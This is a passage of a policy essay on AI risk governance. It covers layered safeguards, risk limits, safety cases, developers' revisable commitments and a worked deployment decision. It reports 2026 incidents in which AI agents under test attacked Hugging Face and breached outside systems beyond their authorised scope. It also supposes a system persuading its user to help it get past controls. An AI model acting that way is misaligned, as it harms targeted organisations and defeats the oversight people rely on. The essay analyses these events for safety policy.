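Tao writes that each of his mandates is independent of the others. This is true in that a legislature could enact any one of them alone. Layered defence needs a different kind of independence, where one mandate's failure does not make the others more likely to fail. Tao says that AIM 3 relies on AIM 5, the ban on AI systems owning resources.

| Single cause | Mandates it can defeat |
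|---|---|
| A system persuades its user to help it | AIM 2, because she doesn't override it; AIM 3, because she authorises the spending; and in effect AIM 5, if she holds money for it |
| The system and its user rely on the same false data | AIM 1, AIM 2 and AIM 3 |
| A thief runs a copy without its built-in controls | AIM 1, AIM 2 and AIM 3 |
| A country adopts none of the mandates | All six, for developers in that country |

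Suppose the three mandates inside the system each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions would get through. But suppose that in 5% of cases the system has persuaded its user, so that she neither overrides it nor withholds authorisation. In those cases only AIM 1 can still stop the action, and the overall share that gets through is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 1 in 170. Cases with a persuaded user account for 84% of the dangerous actions that get through.

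In this example, human error is the common cause of the mandates' failures, so its frequency largely determines how well they work. Tao instead presents it as what remains after the mandates take effect.

His remedies for it are mainly education and penalties. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards for machinery and other products rank protective measures by reliability. Designs that remove the hazard come first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users, which people may not follow. An AI system that lacks a dangerous capability would belong in the first group, but Tao rejects governing capabilities. He therefore relies on one of the least reliable measures for the failure that matters most.

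Organisations can do more than train individuals. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, one that runs dangerous technology while avoiding catastrophic errors. Such organisations give operating staff the power to act and keep managers available at all times. At an AI company, a technician who saw an agent misbehaving could then stop it without waiting for a meeting.

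Developers often publish safety frameworks without naming who is responsible for the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. Only Microsoft explicitly named the owners of its risks, and nine developers scored 25% or less on this point. Only G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, had a management committee dedicated to risk. The scores cover only the documents, so a company may be better organised than its framework suggests.

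### What the incidents of 2026 showed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 1%, METR would have expected about 12 to take part. Agents from one developer in the same test are therefore poor safeguards against each other.

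The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The delay shows that being able to stop a system is of little use until somebody knows it needs stopping. The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests going back to April, but the company disclosed them only on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

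Anthropic then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training again reached an outside system without permission. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

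These pauses show that developers can stop, even when it delays a product, though Tao writes that the main players in AI are generally unwilling to stop or slow down. But the developers stopped only after their safeguards had failed. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and its decision didn't bind anyone else. The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the changes made over the summer had not been enough.

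The incidents also add to the evidence on loss of control. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they graded gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Hugging Face, by contrast, was a real company with real systems. However, several of the tests gave agents hacking tasks, so the incidents don't show how often agents would exceed their limits in ordinary work. Exceeding those limits is also a much smaller failure than escaping human control for good.

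### Limits on acceptable risk

If safeguards will sometimes fail, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safety engineers often sort risks into three levels. They reject a risk above an upper limit whatever its benefits, and accept one below a lower limit without further work. Between the two limits, they reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost far more than the improvement is worth.

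In American aviation, the regulator requires that a failure that would probably destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and Ziosi and colleagues note that developers usually state these limits as capabilities rather than as probabilities of harm. For example, a company may promise extra safeguards once a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Such a limit is easier to test than a probability of harm, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain with the safeguards in place.

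The EU's code of practice asks developers to add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. If a model poses ten independent risks of catastrophe, each just within a limit of 0.1%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1%. A regulator who wants to keep the combined chance below 0.1% has to limit each risk to about 0.01%.

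### Safety cases

A limit has little effect unless somebody has to show that a system meets it. A developer can show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI agent that manages payments, the developer might claim that the agent cannot move more than $10,000 without approval. The argument would be that the bank enforces the cap, and the evidence would be the bank's settings and the results of attempts to exceed it. A reviewer can then question each step, for instance by asking whether the agent could open a second account.

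Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for some risks. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology, since they can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may create false confidence.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The reviewer of an AI safety case should therefore be independent of the developer and try to prove it wrong.

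The timing of a safety case also matters, because companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training, so a safety case written just before public release would have come too late to prevent them.

### Commitments that developers can rewrite

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* recommends "if-then" commitments, in which a developer commits to take specific precautions or stop if a model reaches a given capability. Several developers have published such commitments. OpenAI applied one in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capabilities and let only a small group of testers use those capabilities.

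A company can also change its commitments. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, it dropped this promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

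The argument for Anthropic's change is serious. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, as in the race model described earlier. But if every developer adopted the same exception, nobody would have to pause in a close race, because nobody would have a significant lead. Close races are also when competition puts the most pressure on safety. An agreement to pause together would avoid this problem, but rivals would need to be able to check on each other. A promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep is a useful statement of intent, but a regulator can't count it as an independent safeguard.

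### Deploying now or testing first

Suppose a developer has a system that would bring a gain of 1 if deployed, while a catastrophe would bring a loss of 10,000, both in invented units. The developer doesn't know which of two kinds of system it has.

| Kind of system | How likely it is | Chance of catastrophe | Average value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 90% | 0.001% | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
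| Dangerous | 10% | 1% | 1 − 100 = −99 |

Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−99) = −9.09. It is a bad choice even though the system is probably the safer kind and a catastrophe is unlikely in either case.

Suppose a perfect test could tell the two kinds of system apart. The developer would deploy a safer system and abandon a dangerous one. This policy is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, before subtracting any loss from the test and the delay. Never deploying is worth 0, so testing first is the best choice as long as that loss is less than 0.81.

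Real tests are not perfect. If the test passes every safer system but also one dangerous system in ten, deploying every system that passes is worth 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 99 = −0.18, so the developer would do better never to deploy. Deployment is worthwhile only if the test misses fewer than about 8% of dangerous systems, which is hard to achieve when models can often recognise a test.

Without a good enough test, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show that the system is dangerous, the regulator will fail, because the system is probably the safer kind, and the developer can go ahead. If the developer has to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.01%, the level at which the expected loss equals the gain, the developer has to wait.

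Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes a 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, modelled on American aviation regulation. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Such a law would also have to say what happens when the results are inconclusive. If the harm could affect everyone, the developer should have to wait, because it chose to create the risk and can do more than anyone else to reduce the uncertainty.

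### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Critics of such calculations object that the probabilities are made up. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Past frequencies don't help, because nothing comparable has happened. There is also no accepted theory for calculating the chance, as there is for calculating an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare.

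Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record on ordinary forecasting questions) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

This is a good reason not to treat −9.09 as a measurement. But a developer who deploys without estimating any probability is still taking a risk. The calculation can show how low that developer would have to believe the risk is. In the example, deploying now is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is the dangerous kind is below about 0.9%. People whose estimates range from 1% to 50% should therefore make the same decision, even though they disagree greatly about the danger. The calculation also shows that a better test would be valuable, which is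 more useful to know than the expected value.

This kind of calculation becomes less useful as the stakes grow. If a catastrophe cost 10 billion units instead of 10,000, a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough to outweigh the gain. Nobody can tell by reflection whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so the decision would depend entirely on a guess.

### Resilience or refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whichever forecast about AI is right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They would use that time to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include repairing vulnerable software and strengthening defences outside the AI model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails whether a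 person or an AI wrote them.

They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which they argue would concentrate power and create single points of failure, since many services would depend on the same few models. This is a good argument about common causes of failure. The Hugging Face attack also offers some support for their approach, because the target disclosed the attack before the developer knew that its own agents were involved.

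In the decision example, resilience reduces the loss from a catastrophe. If backups and faster repairs cut that loss from 10,000 to 500, deploying now would have an expected value of about +0.5, even with no test and the same probabilities. The expected value is positive for any loss below about 990. Resilience is therefore an excellent response to harms that people can recover from, but not to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

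*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) draws a similar distinction. Many technologies become acceptable once they are reliable enough, but the paper recommends continuing to increase the reliability of systems that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas took the stricter position that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, whatever the possible gain. On this view, a sizeable chance of extinction rules out going ahead. Howard's principle that nobody may impose a large risk on people without their consent leads to much the same conclusion, since no developer can obtain everyone's consent.

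The rule cannot forbid every chance of extinction, however small, because humanity already faces some risk from nature. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 that the chance of natural extinction in any given year is below 1 in 14,000, based on how long humans have survived. If the catastrophe in the example were extinction, deploying the system would carry about a 0.1% chance of it, roughly 14 times that upper bound. Someone could reasonably call that chance sizeable and refuse to allow deployment without claiming to know the exact risk.

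Supporters of resilience and supporters of refusal can agree about email fraud and hospital backups. They disagree mainly about whether AI could realistically cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence misunderstand how technology gives people power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, refusal would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a danger that hardly exists, but if they are wrong, societies that relied on resilience would learn of their mistake too late to correct it.
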